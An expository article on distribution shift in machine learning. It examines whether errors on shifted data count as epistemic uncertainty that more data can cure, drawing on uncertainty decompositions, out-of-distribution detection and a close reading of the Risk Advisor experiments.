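# Distribution shift as epistemic uncertainty, and collecting more data as the remedy

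## Distribution shift and the two kinds of uncertainty

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning system and the data it receives in use. A system that reads medical scans or steers a car may do very well on new examples that resemble its training data, but its accuracy often falls on other kinds of examples. Many researchers class the resulting errors as epistemic uncertainty, meaning ignorance that more information could remove, and conclude that the remedy is to collect more data and retrain the system.

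Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, imagine a self-driving car that learned from San Francisco's roads, where snow is unlikely, and then has to drive in Boston in winter. Such a car includes a classifier, a program that labels the object ahead from a camera image, for example as a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle. The classifier alone can illustrate every kind of shift.

### Training, deployment and expected error

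Theorists treat each training example as a pair (x, y), where x is an image and y is its correct label, drawn at random from a probability distribution P, the training distribution. The pairs encountered on the road come from a deployment distribution, Q. In *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, Tasche (2026) calls P the source distribution and Q the target distribution, and counts any difference between them as distribution shift.

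A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake. The simplest one charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk of a classifier h, also called its expected error, is its average loss over the distribution:

R(h) = Σ P(x, y) · ℓ(h(x), y)

The sum runs over all possible pairs (it becomes an integral where inputs are continuous). With the simplest loss, risk is the error rate. Nobody can compute the risk exactly, because P is unknown. Engineers instead compute the average loss on a sample and pick a classifier with a low average.

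This procedure relies on the usual assumption, stated by Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, that the examples are independent draws from the same distribution ("i.i.d."). If the images on the road also come from that distribution, the average loss on examples held back from training is a fair estimate of the risk on the road. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, report that developers often assume training, testing and run-time data all come from the same distribution, which is known as the closed-world assumption. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, write that models tend to generalise well when they have enough data, have suitable built-in assumptions and stay in the training distribution.

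As a hypothetical example of what goes wrong when the assumption fails, suppose the classifier errs on 2% of images of dry roads and 10% of images of wet ones, and 5% of the training images show wet roads. Its risk is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 10% = 2.4%. In a rainier city, where 40% of images show wet roads, its risk is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%. The classifier still gives the same output for each image, so the risk rises only because wet roads have more weight in the average.

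### Four kinds of shift

Any joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that models how students learn, sorts distribution shifts by which of four factors changes. P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) is how probable each label is for a given input. P(y) is how common each class is, and P(x | y) is how often each input occurs within a given class.

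In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. "Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable, and *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) traces the idea to Shimodaira's work of 2000. In Boston in January, the camera's images are whiter, dimmer and lower in contrast, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli give a simpler example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and has to work at night.

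In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. Suppose the car moves, in summer, to a city with half as many cyclists and the same number of pedestrians. Cyclists look the same as before, but the best output for ambiguous images changes. If cyclists and pedestrians were equally common in San Francisco, and each was equally likely to produce a certain blurred shape, the right probability for "cyclist" there was one half. In the new city it is one third.

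Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), the relation between input and label. For example, if regulators reclassify electric scooter riders from pedestrians to vehicles, the same image has a different correct label. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* adds the condition that P(x) stays fixed, which excludes most cases of label shift. It also rates concept shift as perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, since P(y | x) is what a supervised model is trained to estimate.

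Distribution shift can also introduce unseen classes, which are categories that occur in use but were not among the training labels. Training data from a city without snow, for example, would have no label for snowploughs. The classifier cannot answer "none of the above" because its output probabilities must add up to one over the labels it has, so it will classify a snowplough as some mixture of vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist. Rudner and Toner give the example of a classifier for handwritten zip codes, which must divide its scores among the ten digits even when the mark on the page is a squashed bug.

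Authors disagree about where this last kind belongs. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls it semantic shift and distinguishes it from label shift. Hodge and colleagues put new classes under label shift, while Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), mention them under feature shift, his term for covariate shift. Two papers that report results on "label shift" can therefore be about quite different problems.

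A real move to Boston would bring several of these changes at once. Sorting them is still useful because it helps engineers identify what they may carry over from the old city to the new one. Tasche considers the common case where someone has images from the new setting but no labels. He writes that meaningful prediction of those labels is not feasible without some assumption about the nature of the shift.

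### Support

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability. (For continuous inputs, the exact definition uses regions rather than single points.) Wet roads are in the support of the San Francisco distribution because they make up 5% of it. Snow-covered roads are outside the support if it never snows there.

One can estimate the risk in the rainier city from San Francisco data alone by giving each example an importance weight, the ratio of its kind's frequency in the new city to its frequency in San Francisco. Wet images get a weight of 0.40 / 0.05 = 8, and dry ones get 0.60 / 0.95, or about 0.63. The weighted average is 5.2%, which is the correct risk, and calculating it requires no labels from the new city. The same method fails for snow because the San Francisco data has no snowy examples to weight, and the ratio 0.40 / 0 is undefined.

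Tasche assumes the needed condition, absolute continuity, which means that whatever has probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. He calls this "a rather strong assumption", and much of the literature does without it. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, for example, describes covariate shift as a case where the new inputs include regions disjoint from the old ones. Some authors therefore use the same name for a change in how often familiar inputs occur, such as more rain, that others use for the appearance of new kinds of input, such as the first snow.

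Tasche's formal definition of covariate shift has an odd consequence. Under this definition, distributions P and Q are related by covariate shift if a single function gives the probability of each label for each input under both. But P doesn't constrain that function at inputs that never occur under P, so if P and Q shared no inputs, any labelling of the new inputs would satisfy the definition. A pedestrian in the snow is surely still a pedestrian, but people know this from their general knowledge of snow and pedestrians, and no amount of data without snow could establish it.

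Support is a property of the distribution, not of the sample drawn from it. Hodge and colleagues contrast two traffic signs that a car built for the European market might encounter: a rare European sign, present in only a few training images, and a Chinese sign, which the car's designers never meant it to handle. The rare sign would be inside the support even if, by bad luck, the sample contained no picture of it, so engineers cannot tell from the sample alone whether a missing sign is inside or outside the support.

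### Chance and ignorance

Hüllermeier and Waegeman introduce the two kinds of uncertainty by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may well give each answer a probability of one half in both cases. A dictionary would settle the second question, but even a perfect description of the tossing process would yield only probabilities for the first.

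The uncertainty in the coin example is aleatoric (from the Latin for dice). It comes from chance or ambiguity, and it remains even when the true relation between input and label is known. The uncertainty in the dictionary example is epistemic. It comes from ignorance of that relation, so an informed observer would not have it. Many authors, including Hüllermeier and Waegeman, also describe epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part of the total, though the meaning of "reducible" is disputed.

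The car can encounter both kinds of uncertainty. In thick fog, a distant figure may be a cyclist half the time and a pedestrian half the time. This uncertainty is aleatoric, because even the best possible classifier could do no better than 50–50 given only the camera image. A classifier may also be at 50–50 on a road sign that appears in three training images, but that uncertainty is epistemic, because a traffic engineer would read the sign at a glance. The output is the same in both cases, so a single probability per label cannot distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty.

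### Posteriors and ensembles

Bayesian statistics separates them by adding a second layer of probability. One begins with a set of candidate models h, each of which assigns probabilities to labels, and with a prior distribution p(h) that expresses how plausible each model is before any data arrive. After data D, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

p(h | D) ∝ p(h) · p(D | h)

Observing data shifts weight toward the models that made the data probable, which gives a posterior over models. The prediction is the average of the models' probabilities, each weighted by the model's posterior probability. Epistemic uncertainty is the spread of this posterior.

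In the coin example, each model is a possible bias of the coin. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare someone who considers every bias equally plausible with someone who is certain the coin is fair. Averaging over the models, both predict heads with probability one half. If the first person then saw five heads in ten tosses, their posterior would narrow, but their prediction would still be one half.

For a neural network, each model is a setting of its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. A network may have millions of weights, so computing the exact posterior is infeasible. A common substitute is an ensemble. Valdenegro-Toro describes training several networks, typically five, with the same design and data but different random starting weights, and averaging their output probabilities. The networks stand in for a sample from the posterior. As Rudner and Toner explain, the hope is that they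 will agree on inputs similar to the training data and may disagree on inputs that are meaningfully different.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

To turn disagreement into a number one needs a measure of uncertainty, and the usual choice is entropy:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) · log₂ p(y)

A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits, and a 50–50 split has an entropy of 1 bit. A 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits.

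Hüllermeier and Waegeman set out a decomposition that Depeweg and colleagues proposed in 2018. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the expected entropy: compute the entropy of each model's own prediction, then average over the posterior. The remainder is the epistemic part, and it equals a standard quantity of information theory, the mutual information between the label and the model:

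total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

Suppose two equally plausible models classify the same image. Model A assigns 90% to "pedestrian" and 10% to "cyclist", and model B assigns 10% and 90%. The averaged prediction is 50–50, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the expected entropy is also 0.469 bits. The mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, so just over half of the total uncertainty counts as epistemic.

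If both models instead assign 50% to each label, the averaged prediction is again 50–50 and the total uncertainty is again 1 bit. But each model now has an entropy of 1 bit, so the expected entropy is 1 bit and the mutual information is 0, which means all of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric.

Mutual information measures how much knowing the true model would reduce uncertainty about the label, on average. For the two opposed models, learning which is right would reduce that uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.469 bits. Mutual information also measures how much knowing the label would reduce uncertainty about the model, on average. If the object turns out to be a pedestrian, Bayes' rule raises the probability of model A from 50% to 90%, and uncertainty about the model drops by the same 0.531 bits. Where the models agree, the label provides no evidence about which is right, so the mutual information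 is zero, even if both assign 90% to the same wrong label.

For numerical outputs, variance replaces entropy. If one model predicts a stopping distance of 30 metres and another predicts 50, each with a standard deviation of 5, the aleatoric part is the average of their variances, 25, and the epistemic part is the variance of their two predictions, 100.

### Scoring a detector

Engineers would like to use such numbers for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means deciding whether an input comes from a distribution other than the training distribution. A detector computes a score for each input, such as the entropy of the model's prediction, and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold.

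The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the score ranks a random OOD input above a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If three familiar images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and two OOD images score 0.5 and 0.7, the OOD image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold or on how often OOD inputs occur on the road, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms.

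Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and tested it on clothing images from Fashion-MNIST. He used Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each pass, to get varied predictions from a single network. Entropy separated the clothing from the digits with an AUROC of 0.97, but some clothing images had very low entropy and some malformed MNIST digits had high entropy.

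## The argument that shift errors are epistemic and can be cured with data

A car that learned to drive in San Francisco may take a snow-covered cyclist for a road sign. The object is a cyclist all the same, and anybody from Boston could say so. The car seems to have failed because it had not learned enough, which suggests the following argument:

1. Errors on shifted inputs come from ignorance, not from chance.
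2. Ignorance of the true relation between inputs and labels is epistemic uncertainty.
3. Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate.
4. Therefore, the way to cure errors on shifted inputs is to collect more data and retrain.

Authors usually assert only the steps they need. Manning's textbook chapter *Distribution shift* combines premises 1 and 2 in a section heading, "Distribution shift is a form of epistemic uncertainty". Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani (2024) state premise 3 in *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, where they describe epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data can alleviate. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2021) state the conclusion in *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning*. They write that if many of the inputs a model receives in use fall where training examples are sparse,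 the situation "can only be countered by obtaining more training data" for those regions.

The argument is sound only if a single meaning of "epistemic" makes premises 2 and 3 both true. If the word means "removable by data", as Fakour and colleagues' description suggests, premise 3 is true by definition, but premise 2 needs support because data might not remove all ignorance. If it means "due to ignorance", premise 2 is true by definition and premise 3 needs the support.

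Premise 1 isn't true of every shift either. In the earlier example of the rainier city, errors rose because wet roads became more common. The classifier's 10% error rate on wet images could come from ignorance, if it has seen too few of them, or from chance, if spray hides the object. If spray is the cause, more pictures of it will not help. A different sensor might, and Lahoti and colleagues allow for this when they call such errors irreducible unless engineers collect additional features. But adding a radar changes the input, which is a different remedy from collecting more examples.

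### Ignorance as a safety problem

Varshney (2016) applied a general engineering definition of safety to machine learning in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, and Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) developed it in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*. On this definition, safety means minimising both risk and epistemic uncertainty for outcomes severe enough to count as harms. Risk is the expected loss from an outcome whose probability distribution is known, while epistemic uncertainty arises when the distribution is unknown or only partly known.

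Varshney and Alemzadeh choose not to express all uncertainty as probability, though they note that some decision theorists would. Their epistemic uncertainty therefore differs from the mutual-information measure, which requires a probability for every candidate model. In their terms, someone who can supply those probabilities has already converted some uncertainty into risk.

Ordinary training picks a classifier with a low average loss on a sample, so it deals only with risk. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe several things it leaves out. The training examples may come from a different distribution from the one met in use, and if the training distribution can't be identified, nobody can calculate importance weights to correct for the difference. Even if the distributions match, the sample may contain nothing from large regions where examples are rare, and the classifier's answers there depend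 entirely on its built-in assumptions.

They also count the luck of deployment as epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a diagnostic system has a true error rate of 5% and is used on only ten patients. It has about a 9% chance of making two or more mistakes, an error rate of at least 20% for that group. More training data would not change this unless it also lowered the 5%, since the variation comes from which ten patients it happens to be used on. This looks like chance rather than ignorance, so premise 3 does not fit everything they list under epistemic uncertainty.

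Mismatched training data, however, fits premises 1 and 2 well, and Varshney and Alemzadeh clearly count it as epistemic, but they do not draw the argument's conclusion. They write that epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that one could obtain in principle but that "may be practically intractable to gather". A surgical robot or a self-driving car can face so many possible outcomes that no training set covers even a small share of them. Most of the safeguards they recommend do not involve collecting data.

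Varshney's earlier paper gives a further reason for doubt. He contrasts high-stakes applications, such as diagnosis, lending and sentencing, with low-stakes ones, such as choosing the top story on a news site. The news site can train on billions of examples and try out new versions on its visitors, so it has little epistemic uncertainty. A diagnostic system may make only a few predictions, and its developers often can't be sure that the training patients resemble the new ones. If Varshney is right, data are hardest to get in the applications that most need them.

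### Four kinds of ignorance in physics

Physicists have long separated statistical errors, which shrink as measurements accumulate, from systematic errors, which persist until someone corrects a faulty instrument or assumption. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, apply this distinction within epistemic uncertainty, which they divide into four parts:

- **Training variability.** Training twice on the same data with different random starts gives different models. Better optimisation or an ensemble reduces this part.
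- **Data variability.** Another sample of the same size would have produced a different model. Collecting more data reduces this part.
- **Model bias.** The true relation may lie outside the family of models under consideration, and then even infinite data will not reach it. The remedy is a larger or better-chosen family.
- **Domain shift.** The model meets inputs or conditions for which its training data are not informative. This typically calls for new data, recalibration or explicit knowledge of the new domain.

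Haußmann and colleagues thus classify shift as epistemic, as premise 2 does. But they also classify it as systematic in practice, because it "does not disappear by increasing N in the original domain", where N is the number of examples. On their account, a million more pictures of San Francisco would not fix the car's trouble with snow, so premise 3 needs to specify where the data come from. They also list recalibration and domain knowledge as alternatives to new data, so step 4 would not follow even with that change.

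They propose to measure domain shift by d(p, p̃), the distance between an input's label probabilities in the training domain, p(y | x), and in the new domain, p̃(y | x). They add that this distance is typically unobservable. It also fits the snow problem poorly, because under covariate shift the relation between input and label stays the same, so the distance is zero however badly the car drives. The formula better suits concept shift, as when regulators reclassify scooter riders. Haußmann and colleagues' verbal description, of a model used outside the region its data cover, is closer to what most authors mean when they call shift epistemic.

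### Risk Advisor

Lahoti and colleagues built a tool on this argument, Risk Advisor, which estimates how likely a classifier is to fail on a given input and why. The remedy they recommend depends on the cause. If classes overlap because the data are noisy, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and they advise abstaining or passing the case to a person. If the classifier is too simple for the pattern, they call this model uncertainty and advise using a more expressive classifier. If the training data have gaps, the uncertainty is epistemic, and they advise collecting more data and retraining.

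Haußmann and colleagues would count the too-simple classifier as a case of epistemic uncertainty. Lahoti and colleagues put it in a separate category and use "epistemic" only for ignorance that comes from gaps in the data. Premise 3 is easier to accept under this narrower definition, but that is partly a matter of terminology.

The tool treats the classifier as a black box and needs only its training data and predictions. Lahoti and colleagues record whether the classifier mislabeled each training example, then train a second model, the meta-learner, to predict these errors, rather than the labels, from the inputs.

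A result from information theory, Fano's inequality, suggests why errors can stand in for labels. Let Y be the label, Z an indicator of whether the prediction is wrong, and K the number of classes:

H(Y | X) ≤ H(Z | X) + P(Z = 1 | X) · log₂(K − 1)

With two classes, the last term is zero because log₂ 1 = 0. Uncertainty about the label then cannot exceed uncertainty about the error, since anyone who knows the prediction and whether it is wrong also knows the label. With ten classes, learning that a prediction is wrong still leaves nine possible labels, and the last term accounts for this remaining uncertainty. The inequality holds for the true probabilities, but the meta-learner supplies only estimates from the training data. Lahoti and colleagues say the inequality inspired their method, but it gives no guarantee under shift.

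The meta-learner is an ensemble of ten gradient-boosted models. Each has 100 or 1,000 small decision trees, built in sequence so that each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. To make the models differ, the researchers give each a different random seed and fit each tree to a random sample of between a quarter and three quarters of the training data.

Each model gives a probability of error. The tool uses the average of these probabilities as its estimate of model uncertainty, and splits the entropy of that average into aleatoric and epistemic parts in the usual way.

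Near a noisy boundary between classes, the training data contain both correct and incorrect predictions, so all ten models should give middling probabilities. If the classifier separates curved classes with a straight boundary, its errors cluster together, and all ten models can learn where those errors are. Like other ensemble methods, the method relies on its models disagreeing far from any training data, which they may not do.

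An overall risk score adds the three parts together, so it can rank a doubtful case above a certain failure. An input on which all ten models are certain of an error scores 1, because the probability is 1 and the entropy is 0. An input with a 50% chance of error scores 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and one with a 23% chance scores slightly more than 1. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that the score is neither a probability nor an entropy and defend it by its results.

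### Finding the shifted group

Their first test of shift used artificial data from two Gaussian distributions, which look like two round clouds of points. The training set came from one cloud and the test set from both. A small neural network misclassified points in the new cloud with high confidence. The meta-learner's epistemic uncertainty was low where training points were dense, higher where they were sparse, and especially high around the new cloud, though with some noise.

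Premises 1 and 2 predict this result, but the case is about the easiest one could construct, because the new points lie visibly apart from the old. Lahoti and colleagues ran similar tests for the other two causes of failure, with a linear classifier on two concentric circles and a neural network on noisy, overlapping crescents. In each of the three tests they plotted only the uncertainty that was supposed to rise, so the tests don't show how often epistemic uncertainty also rises when the real cause is noise. Only the paper's introductory example shows all three uncertainties side by side.

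On nine real datasets, the overall risk score separated the classifiers' mistakes from their correct answers with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.98. It usually outperformed both the classifier's own confidence and Trust Score, an earlier method based on distances to training examples. The researchers also simulated passing the riskiest cases to an infallible expert and scored each method's ordering of the cases, with 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. With a classifier trained on white wines and tested on whites and reds, the risk score scored only 0.32 to 0.50.

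These tests used the sum of all three uncertainties, so they are weak evidence on whether shift errors are specifically epistemic. To examine that, Lahoti and colleagues used the epistemic part alone to detect out-of-distribution cases in four datasets with a known shift. They trained wine-quality classifiers on white wines and added reds to the test set. They trained heart-disease classifiers on patients from Cleveland and added patients from other countries, income classifiers on men and added women, and classifiers of bar-exam results on white students and added Black students. Each test set contained equal numbers of familiar and shifted cases, and they repeated each test with four types of classifier.

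| Training group and added group | Epistemic uncertainty (AUROC) | Classifier's own score (AUROC) | Trust Score (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White wine, then red | 0.81–0.91 | 0.25–0.84 | 0.61–0.65 |
| Cleveland patients, then foreign | 0.54–0.74 | 0.55–0.67 | 0.62–0.66 |
| Men's incomes, then women's | 0.48–0.57 | 0.42–0.64 | 0.42 |
| White law students, then Black | 0.68–0.72 | 0.61–0.68 | 0.62–0.68 |

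The wine result is good, and ordinary confidence did much worse. A small neural network's confidence had an AUROC of 0.25, so its confidence was usually higher on the unfamiliar red wines than on the familiar whites.

The census result is close to guessing. Lahoti and colleagues write that the values for epistemic uncertainty are "always > 0.5", but their table lists 0.48 for a support vector machine on the census data. They also write that epistemic uncertainty outperforms classifier confidence and Trust Score for every dataset and classifier. But on the heart data with the small neural network, epistemic uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.54, compared with 0.63 for confidence and 0.65 for Trust Score.

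The census result may be partly due to how decision trees work. In data on men alone, a column for sex has the same value in every row, so no tree can split on it. The meta-learner would then treat a woman's record like that of a man with the same age, education and job. Only differences in the other columns could change its output, and men and women overlap heavily in those columns.

The heart data have a different problem, which is that the "UK" patients seem to be the same American patients as in the training data. They come from a dataset called Statlog, which the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (Heart)* page describes only as similar to a heart-disease database already in the repository. *SGO enhanced random forest and extreme gradient boosting framework*, a paper on predicting heart disease, identifies Statlog as a preprocessed version of the Cleveland data, with 270 records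 against Cleveland's 303. *A systematic review of machine learning in heart disease prediction* also traces it to Cleveland.

This would have made the detector look worse than it was. *Heart Disease Databases* (Aha, 1988), the original documentation, lists 294 Hungarian and 123 Swiss patients. If Lahoti and colleagues drew the foreign cases in proportion to dataset size, Statlog supplied about 39% of them. A detector that flagged every Hungarian and Swiss patient but did no better than chance on the Statlog ones would then have an AUROC of about 0.80. The observed values of 0.54 to 0.74 look less poor compared with that maximum than with a perfect score of 1.

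### Retraining on the held-out pool

Lahoti and colleagues tested whether adding data cures the errors on a shifted group, which detecting the group does not show. They used a logistic regression classifier and a pool of labelled examples kept out of both the training and test sets. They ranked the pool by epistemic uncertainty, added the most uncertain examples to the training data a few per cent at a time, and retrained. After each round they measured accuracy on the shifted group alone. For comparison, they also ranked the pool by the classifier's confidence and by Trust Score, and picked examples at random. They averaged the results over five runs.

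On the heart data, adding 20% of the pool in order of epistemic uncertainty raised accuracy from about 0.6 to 0.9, while the rival methods stalled near 0.7 even with 40%. On red wine, adding 10% of the pool raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, which no rival matched with 40%.

Accuracy improved much less on the other two datasets. Lahoti's doctoral thesis, *Operationalizing Fairness for Responsible Machine Learning* (2021), has clearer graphs of the same experiments, which show that accuracy changed by only one or two percentage points for Black law students and for women in the census data. Accuracy for women started at roughly 86%, so leaving them out of the training data may have done little harm.

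Better detection also did not bring larger gains, since a group that is easy to recognise is not necessarily hard to classify. With logistic regression, the detector's AUROC was 0.72 for the law students, who gained almost nothing, and 0.67 for the heart patients, who gained thirty points.

The thesis's graph labels the thirty-point gain as accuracy on Swiss patients, nearly all of whom had heart disease. In Aha's table, only 8 of the 123 Swiss patients are free of it, compared with 164 of the 303 in Cleveland. A program that answered "diseased" for every Swiss patient would be right 93.5% of the time. Aha also records that an algorithm Detrano and colleagues published in 1989 scored 81% on the Swiss patients. The rise from 0.6 to 0.9 may therefore mean that the classifier learned how common disease was in this group. That is a useful and legitimate way for data to correct a label shift,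 but we cannot tell from accuracy alone whether the classifier got better at telling the sick Swiss patients from the healthy ones.

Lahoti and colleagues do not state which groups the pool contained, but it very probably included the shifted ones. The stated purpose of the experiment was to counter shift by collecting more samples, and more records from Cleveland alone would be unlikely to raise accuracy on Swiss patients by thirty points. If the pool did include the shifted groups, selecting by epistemic uncertainty did well because it picked out the unfamiliar cases sooner than the other methods did.

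In that case the experiment supports a weaker claim than step 4. It shows that labelled examples of the shifted group can help with that group, and that an estimate of epistemic uncertainty can help to pick them out, but not that more data would have helped without examples of the group. The researchers could have tested this with a second pool made up only of new Cleveland patients or new white wines, but they did not report such a comparison.

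The experiment also did not involve collecting any data. The Swiss patients had already been found and examined, and their diagnoses recorded, before the tool ranked any cases. In a real deployment, a hospital would have to notice the shift, obtain suitable patients and wait for their diagnoses. Varshney and Alemzadeh's warning about knowledge that is intractable to gather applies to these steps, which the experiment left out.

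### Shift as a third kind of uncertainty

Some researchers reject premise 2 because they think shift belongs neither with chance nor with ordinary ignorance about the model. In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018), Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales divide predictive uncertainty into three kinds. Data uncertainty is aleatoric, and model uncertainty is uncertainty about the model. Distributional uncertainty arises because the test data differ from the training data, and Malinin and Gales call it an "unknown-unknown".

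They argue that existing methods do not properly separate these kinds of uncertainty, and that this matters because each kind calls for a different action. Bayesian methods represent distributional uncertainty only indirectly, through uncertainty about the model, and other methods treat it as data uncertainty. Their new type of model, the Prior Network, represents distributional uncertainty separately. They report that it could distinguish distributional from data uncertainty, which earlier non-Bayesian methods could not do.

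The snow-covered cyclist shows why one might want a third category of uncertainty. Suppose each of the five networks in an ensemble classifies the cyclist as a road sign with 99% probability. The epistemic and aleatoric parts are then both small, so the prediction looks safe by either measure. But none of the networks was trained on images with snow, and a third measure could reflect that.

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, make this the centre of their case for what they call domain uncertainty. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty both concern the label of a given input x, and both take for granted that x is the kind of thing the model should be judging. Domain uncertainty concerns that assumption. They represent it by p(x | D), the probability of the input given the training data D, and combine it with the prediction:

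p(x, y | D) = p(x | D) · p(y | x, D)

They also argue that disagreement among M equally weighted models can add at most log₂ M bits to the total uncertainty, or 2.32 bits for five models. A mild shift and a drastic one may both come close to this limit and then be hard to tell apart. Adding models raises the limit, but disagreement still measures only how the hypotheses in the ensemble differ, so it can't show that the right hypothesis is missing.

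To test this, Aldomà and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on a mix of 80% CIFAR-10 test photographs and 20% pictures of house numbers. The house numbers did not have systematically higher epistemic uncertainty than the CIFAR-10 photographs. When the researchers discarded the most uncertain images and measured accuracy on the rest, ranking the images by epistemic uncertainty worked worse than ranking them by any other score they compared, including aleatoric uncertainty and the probability of the top label.

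Weighting the predictions by the true probability of each input worked best. No deployed system has access to that probability, so this result is the limit of what a perfect estimate could achieve, and Aldomà and colleagues concede that estimating it for images is very hard. They also concede that one cannot tell from the joint distribution whether noise, ignorance about the model or an unfamiliar input caused the uncertainty, which someone choosing between the remedies in Risk Advisor would still need to know.

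Domain uncertainty covers only some kinds of shift. If regulators reclassify scooter riders as vehicles, the images look the same, so p(x | D) stays high while the classifier's answers become wrong. The same is true if cyclists become half as common, because each cyclist still looks typical. An input can also be unfamiliar without being hard to label. A traffic engineer who had never seen a purple bus could easily name it. The snow example is persuasive because unfamiliarity and ignorance of the label often go together.

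*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), written from the viewpoint of statisticians, concludes that sources of uncertainty are too varied to always be divided into aleatoric and epistemic. It treats distribution shift alongside label noise, measurement error, omitted variables and missing data. Fakour and colleagues report that some authors make distributional uncertainty a third category, but they themselves place it under uncertainty in the data, because it depends on which dataset the developers chose to represent the application. The same failure in the snow can therefore count as epistemic, as distributional or as a problem with the data, depending on the scheme used.

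Someone who rejects premise 2 can still accept the remedy. *Distributional Shift and Distributional Uncertainty*, an online essay about computer vision, describes two responses to errors from shift. Developers can reduce distributional uncertainty by training on a much broader range of data, labelled or unlabelled, or they can try to detect it and act cautiously. The essay also gives practical reasons why broader training may fall short. A large general model usually does worse on a narrow task than a version tuned for that task, but tuning makes the model less reliable elsewhere. A small model, which may be all that the budget or hardware allows, handles a narrower range of inputs to begin with.

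Malinin and Gales also recommend collecting data in active learning, where a system helps choose its own training examples. They take high distributional uncertainty as a sign that one should collect training data from the unfamiliar distribution. Premise 3 doesn't restrict where the data should come from.

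## Reducible by which data?

Definitions of epistemic uncertainty rarely specify which data would reduce it. Mucsányi and colleagues, for instance, write that one can reduce it "by collecting more data or improving the model class". Engineers can collect more images like the ones they have, images from somewhere new, or extra measurements of the same scenes, and these do not all have the same effect.

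### The modeller's choice

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, wrote for engineers who assess risk and reliability. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory (another word for aleatoric) if the modeller sees none. The classification depends on what a particular modeller can do, so two engineers may classify the same uncertainty differently and both be right. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen write, in a passage that Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote, that the terms are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis".

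Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes that overlap when plotted by a single feature. Inside the overlap, nobody can be sure of the class, however many examples they have seen, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. Adding a second feature may separate the classes completely, removing this uncertainty. But the learner then has to find a boundary in a plane instead of on a line, which takes more data, so epistemic uncertainty goes up.

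*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 ICLR blog post by Kirchhof and colleagues, gives a similar case about chatbots. A chatbot's uncertainty about the right answer may be irreducible given only the conversation so far, but the chatbot can ask the user a follow-up question. According to the post, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen had made the same point about engineering models that develop in stages. The uncertainty is epistemic while the modeller is looking for information, becomes aleatoric when the modeller stops, and becomes epistemic again if the modeller thinks of something else to ask.

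The National Academies, reviewing a report on estimating earthquake hazards, called it "undesirable" that epistemic uncertainty depends on which models the analysts select, and asked whether analysts need to separate epistemic from aleatory uncertainty at all. One reason to separate them, given by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, is that ignorance can make events depend on one another. Suppose each of a thousand cars has a 50% chance of misreading a certain sign. If the errors are independent, about 500 cars will misread it. If all the cars run the same classifier and the 50% expresses ignorance of what that classifier has learned, either all of them will misread it or none will. The expected number is 500 in both cases, but the difference matters to a city preparing for accidents.

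### A fixed list of classes

Williams, in the online essay *Distributional Uncertainty*, applies a similar definition to unseen classes. Uncertainty is epistemic if the designer could in theory remove it with the best possible network and as much data as anyone could collect. Errors from shift look epistemic by this test, because they become rarer with more training data. But Williams points out that a classifier that can choose only among three classes must be wrong about an object from a fourth, even if the model is enormous and has trained on a billion images. Williams concludes that uncertainty caused by unknown classes is aleatoric in this setup.

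The designer can make the uncertainty count as epistemic again by redefining the task. One way is to use a model meant to cover every possible class, such as CLIP, which compares images with text descriptions. Another is to add a fourth class called "void" and train on examples of it. The right answer is then one of the model's options, and the model can learn from data to choose it.

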